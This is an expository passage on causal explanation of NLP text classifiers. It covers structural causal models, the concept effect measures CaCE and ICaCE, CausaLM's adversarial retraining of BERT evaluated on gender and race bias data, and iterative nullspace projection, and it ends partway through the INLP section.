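# Counterfactual language models for causal explanation of text classifiers

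## What it means to explain a classifier's decision causally

In natural language processing (NLP), a text classifier is a program that takes in a text and scores each of a fixed set of categories. One classifier may rate restaurant reviews from one to five stars, and another may sort clinical notes by diagnosis. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to 1, and the category with the highest score is the classifier's decision. A causal explanation of that decision states how the scores would change if one property of the text, such as the quality of the service a review describes, were different and everything else about the case stayed the same. The classifier under study is called the explained model.

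Most modern classifiers build on a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned the regularities of language from a large body of text. Much of the early research on causal explanation used BERT, which Google released in 2018. During pretraining, BERT learns to fill in hidden words. The trained network turns any text into a list of several hundred numbers, called the text's representation. A developer then adds a small output layer and trains it on labeled examples, usually together with BERT. The language model φ turns the text X into φ(X), and the classifier f turns φ(X) into a vector of probabilities, with f(X) as shorthand for both steps. Large language models (LLMs) can classify text without an added layer. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, prompted two Llama 2 models to rate reviews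 and used the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 as the scores.

### Concepts instead of words

Several hundred unlabeled numbers are of little use to someone who wants to know why a classifier gave a review two stars. A common remedy is to score each word by its contribution to the output. Concept-based explanations instead measure the influence of properties that people can name, such as a job applicant's gender or professional experience. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) argues that such explanations are easier to communicate, especially for long texts, though researchers have studied them less than word-level ones.

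A concept may not be tied to any one word. A review can convey poor service with "rude", with a story about a forty-minute wait, or with sarcasm. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2021) gives the example of a news article about a politician. If the name is deleted, a classifier trained to identify the politician will probably still get it right, because the choice of politician shapes the topics and much of the other wording. Writing style is even more spread out across a text, and the paper uses it to show why this matters. Suppose a doctor who writes long-winded notes happens to treat many severely depressed patients. A classifier trained on those notes may come to treat long-windedness as a sign of depression. It will look accurate on that doctor's notes but may fail on a colleague's terse ones, and a list of influential words may well not reveal why.

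### How correlation misleads

The simplest way to measure a concept's influence is to compare averages. Collect the reviews that praise the service, collect those that complain about it, and subtract one average score from the other. Suppose that a classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive. It gives 0.9 to every review with good food and 0.3 to every review with bad food, and service makes no difference to it. Restaurants with good kitchens tend to have good waiters, so suppose also that 80% of the good-service reviews praise the food, against 20% of the poor-service reviews. The averages are then:

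good service: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

poor service: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The comparison gives a service effect of 0.36, but the true effect is 0. More reviews would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, created this situation with images, which let them check the answer. Each image contained one red or green bar, and they trained a classifier to tell whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. Recoloring the bars did not change the classifier's output, so the true effect of color was 0.00, yet the difference in averages was 0.21. If the two orientations are equally common, a classifier that identifies every orientation correctly and ignores color produces a difference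 of 0.20 from those percentages alone. The measured difference therefore reflected little more than the make-up of the dataset. In another dataset, where 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red, the classifier did rely on color. The true effect was 0.58, and the difference in averages was 1.00.

Looking inside the model is not enough to show what caused its decision, because a representation can encode the quality of service without the classifier using that information. Gat and colleagues regard inferring that encoded information is used as a widespread error.

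### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

A comparison of averages contains no account of how the texts came to be as they are. A structural causal model supplies one. In the version that Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out, the model has background variables, whose own causes it leaves unexplained, and an equation for every other variable that computes its value from its causes. With probabilities attached to the background variables, the model describes a complete data-generating process. Goyal and colleagues wrote such a model for images, and the CausaLM paper carried it over to text:

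(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε₁)

X = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε₂)

The Cs are concepts and the two εs are independent random noise. The function h determines the concepts, which may well be correlated, and g produces the text. For restaurant reviews, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, assume that the circumstances of a visit shape four concepts (food, service, ambiance and loudness), which in turn shape the review. Other background variables account for features such as style and length.

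An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. The expression do(service = good) replaces the equation for service with the value "good" and leaves the other equations alone. The change spreads only to variables downstream of service, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) stresses. Intervening therefore differs from observing. Reading about good service gives a diner some evidence of a good kitchen, but making the waiters polite does nothing to the kitchen. In the example above, suppose that half of all reviews report good service. Then half of all reviews praise the food, and setting service to either value gives the same average score, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the effect of service is 0.

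A counterfactual concerns one particular case, and Pearl computes it in three steps. One such case is this review from the CEBaB paper: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter."

1. Abduction: infer the background variables from what happened. This diner had fine lobster in a handsome room, met a rude waiter, and writes in clipped phrases.
2. Action: replace the equation for service with "service = good".
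3. Prediction: run the altered model with the inferred background. The result is something like "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."

That last sentence is the counterfactual text, and the classifier's score for it is the counterfactual prediction. With fewer steps, the procedure answers easier questions, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains. Without the action step, it describes which things tend to occur together. Without the abduction step, it gives the result of an intervention on the whole population. Only the full procedure answers a question about this review, and it has the strictest requirements, since the model must specify both the form of the equations and the distribution of the noise. A recent restatement, *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), calls the procedure elegant but warns that its prerequisites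 may limit where it applies.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Even without the full model, a researcher can sometimes recover the effect of an intervention from ordinary data by holding the right variables fixed. The choice of variables depends on the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which.

A confounder influences both the treated concept, meaning the concept whose effect the researcher wants, and other parts of the text that may move the classifier. How well a restaurant is run is a confounder for service, because a good manager hires both good waiters and good cooks. Nobody records the quality of management in a review dataset, but in this example its influence on the classifier passes through the food. Holding food fixed therefore closes the path. The procedure is called adjustment:

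E[f(X) | do(service = s)] = Σ E[f(X) | service = s, food = v] × P(food = v), summed over the values v of food

The score is 0.9 among the good-food reviews and 0.3 among the bad-food reviews, whatever the service, so the false effect of 0.36 disappears. In the full restaurant graph, Gat and colleagues find that measuring the effect of service requires adjusting for food, ambiance and loudness. They use Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that the chosen variables block every path that starts with an arrow into the treated concept, and that the concept affects none of them.

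*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) lists the assumptions behind adjustment, which are hard to satisfy with text. The measured variables must capture all of the confounding, and no test on the data can confirm that they do. Each value of the treated concept must also have some chance of occurring with every combination of the other variables. If a text's wording nearly determines the concept's value, there are few or no texts with the same wording and the opposite value to compare it with.

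A mediator passes on part of the treated concept's effect. The CEBaB graph has no arrows between concepts, but suppose good service also made diners like the ambiance more, so that they praised it in 70% of cases after good service and 20% after poor service. A classifier in this example starts from a score of 0.2, adds 0.3 for good service and adds 0.4 for good ambiance. The direct effect of service, with ambiance held fixed, is 0.3. The total effect includes the change in ambiance caused by better service, so it is 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5. A developer would use the direct effect to learn whether the classifier reacts to remarks about service, and the total effect to learn how better service would change a restaurant's scores. Adjusting for ambiance gives only the direct effect.

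A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed creates a correlation between them. The diner's star rating is a collider because it depends on both food and service. Suppose diners give three stars exactly when one of the two was good and the other bad. Among three-star reviews, the first classifier, which responds only to food, gives 0.3 to those with good service, because their food was bad, and 0.9 to those with poor service, because their food was good. Service now appears to have an effect of −0.6, which is further from the true effect of zero than the unadjusted 0.36. Gat and colleagues therefore insist that the adjustment must not include the star rating.

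### Measuring a concept's effect

The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the average change in the classifier's output when an intervention moves a concept from the value c to the value c′:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Goyal and colleagues defined it in 2019 for concepts that are either present or absent and extended it to concepts with several values. It is what statisticians call an average treatment effect, with a concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. They use the name CONEXP, for conditional expectation, for the same expression without the do-operator:

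CONEXP = E[f(X) | C = c′] − E[f(X) | C = c]

CONEXP is the comparison of averages that gave 0.36 for service. It equals CaCE when nothing confounds the concept. This would hold, for instance, if a coin toss had decided the quality of service at every visit.

CaCE depends on both the classifier and the data-generating process, so the same classifier can have a different CaCE on reviews of fast-food chains than on reviews of expensive restaurants. Its definition also assumes that an intervention can change one concept without changing the others, which is not possible when concepts are mutually exclusive. CaCE also depends on which concept values are chosen as c and c′. In CEBaB, a concept can be positive, negative or unknown, so deleting a complaint about the waiter (negative to unknown) is a different change from turning it into praise (negative to positive).

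The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, concerns a single text. Abraham and colleagues introduced it in 2022. In the notation of Toker and colleagues, where x is the actual text and ε the noise behind it:

ICaCE(x) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = ε] − f(x)

The 2022 definition holds fixed the state of affairs behind the review and averages over the remaining randomness in the text. Toker and colleagues fix every noise variable, and their language model always gives the same output for the same input, so the average is just one prediction on one text. CaCE is the reference for global explanations, which describe the classifier's behavior over a population of texts, and ICaCE is the reference for local ones.

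The two can differ, as the ambiance example shows. Suppose the noise behind ambiance is a random number between 0 and 1, and the diner praises the ambiance when the number is below 0.2 after poor service, or below 0.7 after good service. One review complains of both service and ambiance, so its score is 0.2. We can infer by abduction that its number was at least 0.2. Of the numbers from 0.2 to 1, 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 are below 0.7, so after good service the diner would have praised the ambiance with probability 0.625. The expected effect for this review is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.55, slightly above the population average of 0.5.

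Even this figure depends on how the noise enters. Suppose instead that two independent random numbers determine ambiance, one used after good service and the other after poor service. The complaint about ambiance then gives no information about what ambiance would have been after good service, so the probability goes back to 0.7 and the effect for this review becomes 0.58. Every intervention still gives the same averages as before, so no experiment on the population could decide between 0.55 and 0.58. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the general point that two models can have the same graph and give the same results for every intervention, yet give different counterfactuals.

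With more than two classes, the effect is a vector. In a three-class example from the CausaLM paper by Feder and colleagues, a classifier outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original text and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for the counterfactual one. The change is (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3). They summarize it by adding the absolute values, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. This sum is easy to compare across concepts, but it counts the 0.3 of probability that moved twice, once in the classes that lost it and once in the class that gained it. It also drops the direction, so 0.6 alone does not show which class gained. Averaging can hide effects entirely. If a change of gender raises the score of half the applicants by 0.3 and lowers that of the other half by 0.3, CaCE is 0 even though every applicant's score changes.

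### Effects on the model and effects in the world

All of these quantities describe the classifier's output. A concept also affects real outcomes, and its effects on the output and on real outcomes are easy to confuse because the same data often contain both. In a toy example from Abraham and colleagues, the lobster review has an overall human rating of 4 out of 5. The version with a friendly waiter gets a 5, and a version with terrible lobster gets a 2. Service therefore has an effect of +1 on the human rating, and food has an effect of −2. For the classifier that responds only to food, the effect of service on the output is still 0. An explanation method that learned from human ratings would wrongly report that this classifier responds to service.

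A feature can also affect a classifier's prediction without affecting the outcome being predicted. In a hypothetical case from Feder and colleagues, a research center trains a classifier to detect a medical condition in records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so the classifier learns to give weight to formatting markers. Putting a record into another hospital's format then changes the prediction but not the patient's illness. Developers often hope to find such gaps between the effect on the model and the effect in the world.

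### The text that nobody has

In medicine, the effect of a treatment on an individual can't be measured directly because, as Pearl notes, nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment, so one outcome is missing. With a classifier, the missing piece is the input, since anyone with access can run the classifier on as many texts as they like and observe the scores. The diner with the rude waiter wrote one review, and the review that the same diner would have written after the same dinner with a friendly waiter does not exist. Gat and colleagues add that deriving it exactly would require the complete data-generating process, which no one has for a real problem.

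Writing the missing text by hand is harder than the lobster example suggests. Feder and colleagues ask the reader to imagine turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else constant. Even small changes raise questions that only a causal graph can answer. An editor converting a text from American to British English will change "colors" to "colours", but whether to change "congress" to "parliament" depends on whether the country is assumed to affect the text's topic or only its spelling.

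Researchers therefore approximate the counterfactual. CausaLM retrains the language model to remove the concept from its representation, so it needs no new text. Abraham and colleagues had people edit real reviews to provide reference effects. Other methods change the representation directly, have a language model rewrite the text, or look for a real text that differs in the right way.

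## Retraining a language model to forget a concept

CausaLM, which Feder and colleagues published in 2021, changes the language model instead of the text, because text generators at the time could seldom produce realistic text to a given specification. They continued BERT's training until its representation contained as little information as possible about the treated concept. Then they trained a second classifier on the new representation and compared its outputs with those of the explained model. A large difference suggests that the concept had a large influence.

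### From a causal graph to a new representation

The procedure starts with a causal graph. In the CausaLM paper's running example, a commentary on a State of the Union address by Donald Trump uses adjectives such as "masterful" and "sunny" close to "petty" and "vindictive". Suppose a classifier rates such articles as positive or negative, and someone wants to know whether the adjectives drive its decisions. In the graph, arrows run from the adjectives and the politician discussed to the text, from the text to its representation, and from the representation to the classifier's output. A dashed line joins the two concepts, because a liberal commentator may choose harsher adjectives for a conservative politician. Articles with many flattering adjectives therefore tend to be about different politicians than articles with few.

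The researcher uses the causal graph to choose a treated concept for BERT to forget and control concepts for it to keep. Here, adjectives are the treated concept and the politician is a control concept. Without the control, retraining BERT to forget adjectives might also remove information about the politician, and the comparison would then count the politician's influence as an effect of the adjectives.

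CausaLM replaces the process that produces a text's representation, whereas writing a counterfactual text would mean replacing the process that produces the text itself. The method relies on the simplifying assumption that the concepts generate the representation directly. Feder and colleagues compare it to what Pearl calls process control, which means intervening on the process that a treatment affects.

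The new representation, φ′, has to meet two requirements. Take two texts X and X′ that match in everything except the treated concept. The representation should not distinguish them:

φ′(X) = φ′(X′)

The retrained model should also encode all the other concepts in much the same way as the original φ does. Forgetting the one concept is not enough, since a model that turned every text into the same list of numbers would forget it completely.

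### Adversarial training and gradient reversal

Developers sometimes train BERT further on other tasks or data after its pretraining and before training the classifier on labeled examples. CausaLM uses this stage to make BERT forget a concept. BERT continues its two pretraining tasks, filling in hidden words and judging whether one passage follows another, and also trains to predict the control concept. The fourth task, predicting the treated concept, is adversarial because BERT is trained to make that prediction impossible. Each task has its own small output layer, called a head, on top of the shared network.

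The full loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is an average over n training texts:

L = (1/n) Σ (L_mlm + L_nsp + L_cc − λ L_tc)

L_mlm is the loss for predicting hidden words (masked language modeling), and L_nsp is the loss for predicting whether one passage follows another (next sentence prediction). L_cc and L_tc are the losses for the control concept and the treated concept. If there are several control concepts, each has its own loss term. λ sets how much weight forgetting the treated concept gets relative to the other terms.

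Every term is a cross-entropy, which for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head assigned to the right answer. If the treated concept is gender and the head assigns the correct gender a probability of 0.9, its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If the representation contains no information about gender, and men and women are equally common, the head can do no better than assign each a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693. The total loss subtracts this term, so the increase from 0.105 to 0.693 lowers the total by 0.588 when λ is 1.

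Because of the minus sign, however, training that lowered L by adjusting every weight in the network could make the head worse at predicting gender while leaving gender easy to detect in the representation. Gradient reversal, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, prevents this. Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Training computes these gradients from the output back toward the input. An extra layer between BERT and the treated-concept head passes the representation to the head unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on its way back to BERT. The head still learns from the ordinary gradient and gets better at detecting gender, while the reversed gradient moves BERT's weights in the direction that makes detection harder. For example, if slightly increasing some BERT weight would help the head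 recognize women's names, ordinary training would raise that weight and reversed training lowers it.

The language model and the head that predicts the concept improve by training against each other. Ideally, the head ends up predicting the concept no better than chance. A head that is confidently wrong doesn't show that the model has forgotten the concept, because the head could become right by swapping its answers, and ordinary training soon leads it to do so.

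The head needs a task that captures the concept, and Feder and colleagues designed one for each of four concepts. For gender and race, the head classified the gender or race of the person in the text, and each concept was the control for the other. For adjectives, they hid all the adjectives in a text along with an equal number of other words, and the head had to tell which of the hidden words were adjectives. The control task was to label every word that wasn't an adjective with its part of speech. They left adjectives out of this task entirely because giving them a "none of these" label would have taught BERT to recognize the words it was supposed to ignore. For topics, the head predicted whether a topic was more prominent in a text than in the median text, and the control concept was a second, related topic.

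They retrained all 12 layers of BERT for five passes through the data. Training on both added tasks typically converged after one or two passes, though the control task caused a sharp rise in the loss during the first. They used λ = 1 and a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and did not tune these settings because there were so many combinations of data and models.

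### The estimator, as defined and as computed

In the last stage, training on labeled examples, the original BERT and the retrained one each get a classifier. Call the explained model's output f(φ(X)) and the second classifier's output f′(φ′(X)). Feder and colleagues named their estimator the Textual Representation-based Average Treatment Effect, or TReATE:

TReATE = ‖ E[f(φ(X))] − E[f′(φ′(X))] ‖

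The bars stand for the sum of absolute values over all classes. The paper's formula uses the same f on both sides, but the experiments train a separate classifier for each representation.

The formula takes an average difference and then measures its size. For N test texts, the computed version measures the size of each difference and then averages:

TReATE, as computed = (1/N) Σ ‖ f(φ(xᵢ)) − f′(φ′(xᵢ)) ‖

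The result depends on whether differences are taken before or after averaging. Suppose the explained model gives each of two reviews a 0.6 probability of being positive, and the second classifier gives them 0.7 and 0.5. Both classifiers average 0.6, so the formula yields 0. The computed version yields 0.2, because the probability of each of the two classes changes by 0.1 in each review. The computed version can never be lower than the formula's value, because differences in opposite directions do not cancel in it.

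Averaging the sizes of the differences between predictions therefore reveals effects that would cancel out in CaCE. However, two separately trained classifiers give slightly different predictions for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as their random starting weights, and these differences also add to the average. Even if the explained model did not use gender at all, the estimate would be above 0. One could gauge how far above 0 by training the explained model twice with different seeds and comparing the two copies.

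Later papers differ on whether to keep the sign of the difference. *LIBERTy*, by Toker and colleagues, averages signed differences. *Seeing Through VisualBERT* (2024), which applies CausaLM's idea to a classifier of internet memes, measures the effect on each meme as the absolute difference between two predictions. It creates the counterfactual representation by setting one concept's weight to zero inside the model, so it needs no adversarial retraining.

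Training a second classifier can also lower the estimate, because the new classifier may rely more on the information that remains. If BERT is retrained to forget the quality of service, a new classifier of restaurant reviews can partly compensate by giving more weight to food, which tends to be good where service is good. Its outputs may then stay close to the explained model's even if the explained model relied heavily on service.

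### Reviews without adjectives and sentences with swapped names

To test the estimates, Feder and colleagues needed texts whose counterfactual versions they could produce directly. Their first source was a collection of reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and movies, each labeled positive or negative. A program tagged the parts of speech, and they deleted every adjective, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". This method takes little effort and can cover thousands of reviews. But it sometimes damages the grammar, and the measured effect may then include the classifier's reaction to broken sentences.

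For gender and race, they built a synthetic dataset, the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), and trained a classifier to name the mood of each text, such as anger, sadness, fear or joy. EEEC extends an older corpus for detecting bias, whose sentences came from 11 templates with slots for a name and an emotion word. Those sentences had a median length of six words, and a classifier trained on them could memorize which emotion word went with which mood. EEEC has 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, with a median length of 14 words. The researchers added places, times and family members, as well as emotion words that fit more than one mood. They also wrote 13 filler sentences with no emotional content and made three of them especially common with each mood, which gave the classifier other clues to learn from.

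Every EEEC sentence has two counterfactuals, one for gender and one for race. Changing the gender turns "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" into "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym", and changing the race turns it into "Nia feels excited as she walks to the gym". Only the gender swap changes pronouns as well as the name. The true effect of either concept is the average size of the change in the explained model's probabilities between the original sentence and its counterfactual. The same classifier scores both, so differences between training runs do not affect the result. But the new name is chosen at random from a list, so the measured effect includes any change caused by that particular name.

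Each dataset has three versions, which differ in how strongly the treated concept correlates with the label. The *Balanced* version has no planted correlation, the *Gentle* version a weak one and the *Aggressive* version a strong one. For adjectives, the *Gentle* version discards the half of the negative reviews with the highest share of adjectives, and the *Aggressive* version also discards the half of the positive reviews with the lowest share. This raised the correlation between adjectives and positive labels from 0.056 to 0.4 and then to 0.76. For gender, skewing the choice of names raised the correlation from 0.001 to 0.074 and then to 0.245, and the figures for race are very similar. The concept helps a classifier trained on skewed data predict the label, so a good estimate of the concept's effect should rise along with the true effect.

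### Estimates against true effects

For adjectives, Feder and colleagues report that CausaLM's estimates stayed close to the true effects, however strong the planted correlation was. This is the cleanest of the comparisons, because deleting the adjectives from a text and removing them from a representation are the same kind of change. The results on EEEC were:

| Concept and dataset version | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
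|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, *Balanced* | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, *Gentle* | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender, *Aggressive* | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, *Balanced* | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, *Gentle* | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race, *Aggressive* | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

Each of the six CausaLM estimates is within 0.04 of the true effect. The estimates also distinguish the one large race effect from the two small ones, which matters most to someone checking a classifier for bias. Feder and colleagues conclude that the method detects bias when it exists and works well even when the true effect is close to zero.

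CausaLM's estimates are less accurate in relative terms. In the *Balanced* version, the estimate for gender is 45% too high, and the one for race is more than three times the true effect. CausaLM also puts the two small race effects in the wrong order. Five of the six estimates are too high, and the only one that is too low is for the largest effect. Chance differences between two classifiers would produce this kind of pattern, because a fixed amount of noise distorts estimates of small effects the most. The published confidence intervals don't show whether this is the cause, because they reflect the variation between texts within one training run. Another seed could move an estimate outside its interval.

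The close matches also warrant caution because CausaLM's estimates and the true effects rest on different comparisons. The true effect for gender or race compares a man with a woman, or a European name with an African-American one, while CausaLM compares a representation that encodes the concept with one that does not. Suppose a classifier without access to race gives a blend of the answers it would otherwise give for the two races. Each answer then differs from an even blend by half the distance between them, and with an uneven blend the average difference is smaller still. An ideal removal in the *Aggressive* race experiment would therefore give an estimate of at most about 0.17, half the true effect of 0.345, but the actual estimate was 0.332. A retrained classifier may not blend its answers this way, but the close match may be partly due to two errors that offset each other, with removal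 making the estimate too small and retraining making it too large.

INLP, an earlier method that removes linearly encoded information about a concept from a finished representation, gave estimates that were far too high. For race in the *Balanced* version, its estimate was 0.591, about 40 times the true effect. Feder and colleagues attribute the overestimates to INLP's lack of control concepts, without which it also removes whatever is correlated with the treated concept. Part of INLP's estimate may also reflect a difference in classifiers. Feder and colleagues' own classifier received the representation of every word in the text as well as a summary vector, whereas for INLP they used a simpler classifier, logistic regression, that received only the summary vector.

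Comparing averages also underestimated the effect. For gender, CONEXP gave 0.02, 0.076 and 0.057 in the three versions, while the true effect rose from 0.086 to 0.210. Confounding probably explains little of the shortfall in the *Balanced* version, because the names there were random. More likely, opposite shifts cancel out in CONEXP but not in the true effect as measured here. Another common check compares the classifier's accuracy on texts with and without the concept. For gender, that gap was 0.003 in both the *Balanced* and the *Aggressive* version, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the growing reliance on gender.

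In the *Balanced* results, gender affected the classifier's output even though it had no correlation with mood in the training data. Feder and colleagues infer that BERT already contained gender-related information that carries over to later tasks. Gender's effect was about six times that of race, although part of the gap may come from pronouns, since swapping gender changes more of the sentence than swapping race does.

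### Checks that need no true effect

Outside such experiments, the true effect is unknown, so Feder and colleagues propose two checks on the retrained model that don't require counterfactual texts.

The first test is whether BERT has forgotten the treated concept. The researchers trained new classifiers to predict the concept from the representations of three models: the original BERT, the retrained BERT, and a BERT given extra training on the same texts without the adversarial task. Accuracy was very high with the original and extra-trained models, in some cases almost 100%. With the retrained model, it fell to slightly above chance for gender and adjectives, and fell less for race and topics.

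They present this only as a sanity check, since low accuracy shows that one kind of classifier could not use the information, which may still be there in another form. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, raise the same concern about gradient reversal in general, citing a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg that found it does not remove the information completely. Leftover information is a particular worry for CausaLM because a new classifier trains on the altered representation. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) explains that a model kept frozen after the removal cannot recover the concept's original value, whereas later training can make this possible. Any traces that the new classifier picks up bring its outputs closer to the explained model's, so the estimate is too low.

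The second check is whether BERT has kept the control concept. On this check, the retrained model's accuracy was 2 to 10 percentage points below the original's. Feder and colleagues regard this loss as small, and it is small compared with the loss for the treated concept. But a 10-point loss could matter where the true effect is as small as 0.014, because CausaLM attributes any resulting change in the outputs to the treated concept. The check also covers only the concepts that someone thought to test, so it cannot rule out damage to an unknown confounder.

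The topic experiments rely on indirect evidence because deleting a few words can't turn a movie review into a kitchen appliance review, so there are no counterfactual texts and no known true effects. Feder and colleagues used a statistical model that describes each text as a mixture of 50 topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together. For movie reviews and for book reviews, they took the most typical topic as the treated concept and the next most typical as the control. Topics are confounded by construction because their shares in a text add up to 1, so a text with less of one topic must have more of another.

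They expected forgetting the movie topic to matter most for movie reviews, and it did. In the *Balanced* version, the estimate was 0.207 for movies, 0.147 for kitchen appliances and 0.140 for electronics. In the *Aggressive* version, it was 0.605 for movies and 0.492 for DVDs, but only about 0.27 for appliances and electronics. The book topic also had its largest effect on book reviews. Adding a second control topic changed the movie estimates little, from 0.207 to 0.190 in the *Balanced* version and from 0.605 to 0.607 in the *Aggressive* version.

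The ranking is convincing, but the sizes of the estimated effects are harder to trust. The movie topic makes up 0.3% of the mixture in the median electronics review, but forgetting it appears to change the classifier's output by 0.140. Some of that change could be real, since the absence of movie talk is also information. But one would also expect roughly this result if chance differences between two classifiers kept every estimate above some minimum.

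### Using the retrained model to reduce bias

The retrained model also has a use of its own. A classifier that cannot see a concept cannot rely on it, so it should cope better when a correlation from the training data no longer holds. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the *Aggressive* data and tested them on *Balanced* data, where the planted correlation was gone. The classifiers had these accuracies:

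| Concept | Original BERT | Extra training only | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.793 |
| Topics | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.742 |
| Gender | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| Race | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.970 |

Accuracy on *Balanced* data rose most, by 16 points, when BERT was retrained to forget topics. The classifier based on the original BERT had learned to judge reviews largely by their topic, and it did little better than chance on this data. Extra training without the adversarial task slightly lowered accuracy in all four cases (middle column), so the gains didn't come merely from training on more reviews.

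These gains are in some ways firmer evidence than the effect estimates because they are measured against the correct answers, so two classifiers can't inflate them just by disagreeing. They show that forgetting the concept reduced the classifier's reliance on it, but not that TReATE had measured that reliance correctly. The test also favors the method, because the developers knew which correlation was misleading and chose the concept to forget accordingly.

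### What forgetting cannot do

CausaLM can remove a concept but cannot switch it to another value. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that removal often does not answer the question people have. Someone who suspects a hiring tool of bias wants to know how it would have scored a woman's application if it had come from a man, and an applicant with no gender is not a realistic alternative. Such a text is also hard to write in English because gendered words like "he" and "her" are so common. The size of the effect also does not show which group the classifier favors. Partly for this reason, Lemberger and Saillenfest developed a method for setting a representation to a chosen value of a concept. They tested it on EEEC+, their synthetic dataset for swapping concept values, which includes a concept with more than two values.

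Removing a concept has a related weakness when concepts are correlated. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes this weakness for large language models that answer questions. If an editor deletes a patient's race from a question, the model may still infer it from the patient's name. Replacing "Black" with "White" is less prone to this problem because the model can use the stated race. CausaLM's adversarial task discourages such inferences by penalizing any trace of race in the representation, including traces from names. But if BERT can no longer infer a person's likely race from their name, it has also lost some of the information it encoded about names.

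Every estimate also depends on a causal graph that the researcher assumes, since the graph determines which control concepts BERT should keep. Feder and colleagues defend this by arguing that any explanation of a model rests on assumptions about how concepts are connected, and that stating them openly lets others test them.

Cases where one concept causes another are harder. Feder and colleagues imagine a hospital whose classifier reads clinical notes and decides whether a patient should stay or go home. Depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts all influence the doctor's recommendation, which determines the text of the note. Removing depression from the representation therefore also removes part of the recommendation. CausaLM would measure depression's total effect, including its effect through the recommendation. It could not isolate the direct effect, because no representation can keep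 everything about the recommendation while losing everything about one of its causes. Removing the recommendation makes even less sense, since under this causal graph a note without one would be blank. If depression were the recommendation's only cause, nobody could tell what the doctor would have recommended without it, and Feder and colleagues conclude that neither concept's effect could be estimated.

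CausaLM also requires a separate retrained language model and classifier for each treated concept, along with labels for both the treated and the control concepts. The researcher needs the language model's weights too, so the method does not work for a model available only through an online service.

The evidence for the method is also limited by the test data. EEEC provides exact counterfactuals only for stilted sentences built from templates, and the counterfactuals for the real reviews come from automatic deletion. Feder and colleagues considered a dataset with both natural texts and precise counterfactuals crucial for further progress. CEBaB, which contains restaurant reviews edited by people, appeared the following year, and Abraham and colleagues tested CausaLM and other methods on it.

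## Erasing or changing a concept inside the model

CausaLM requires training a new language model and a new classifier for every treated concept. A less compute-intensive approach keeps all the weights fixed and edits the representation that the language model passes to the classifier. The model being explained then scores both the original and the edited representation, so chance differences between two training runs cannot affect the estimate.

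As a toy example, suppose each representation has only two numbers, and the language model turns a review into (3, 4). The first number encodes the quality of service, with positive values for good service, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The classifier has weights 0.5 and 0.2, so it computes the sum s = 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.3. It then applies the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives the review a 0.91 probability of being positive.

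Erasing the concept sets the first number to 0. The representation becomes (0, 4), the sum falls to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69. Reversing the concept gives (−3, 4), a sum of −0.7 and a probability of 0.33. So the effect of service is −0.22 by erasure and −0.58 by reversal. Erasure estimates how the classifier would score the review without any information about the service, and reversal estimates the score if the service had been bad. Reversal is a form of steering, which means moving a representation toward a chosen value of a concept.

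### Iterative nullspace projection

In a real model nobody knows the concept's direction in advance, and a concept such as gender leaves traces in many directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a way to find them from labeled examples. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, known as a probe, to predict the concept from the representations. The probe's weights form a direction w.
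2. Remove that direction from every representation x. With w scaled to length 1, the new representation is x′ = x − (w · x) w.
3. Train another probe on the new representations. Stop when no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

The product w · x measures how far x extends along w. In the toy case it is 3, and subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from x leaves (0, 4). After the second step, the old probe gives every text the same score. The nullspace in the method's name is the set of representations that a probe scores as zero. One round is rarely enough, because the next probe finds another direction that still predicts the concept.

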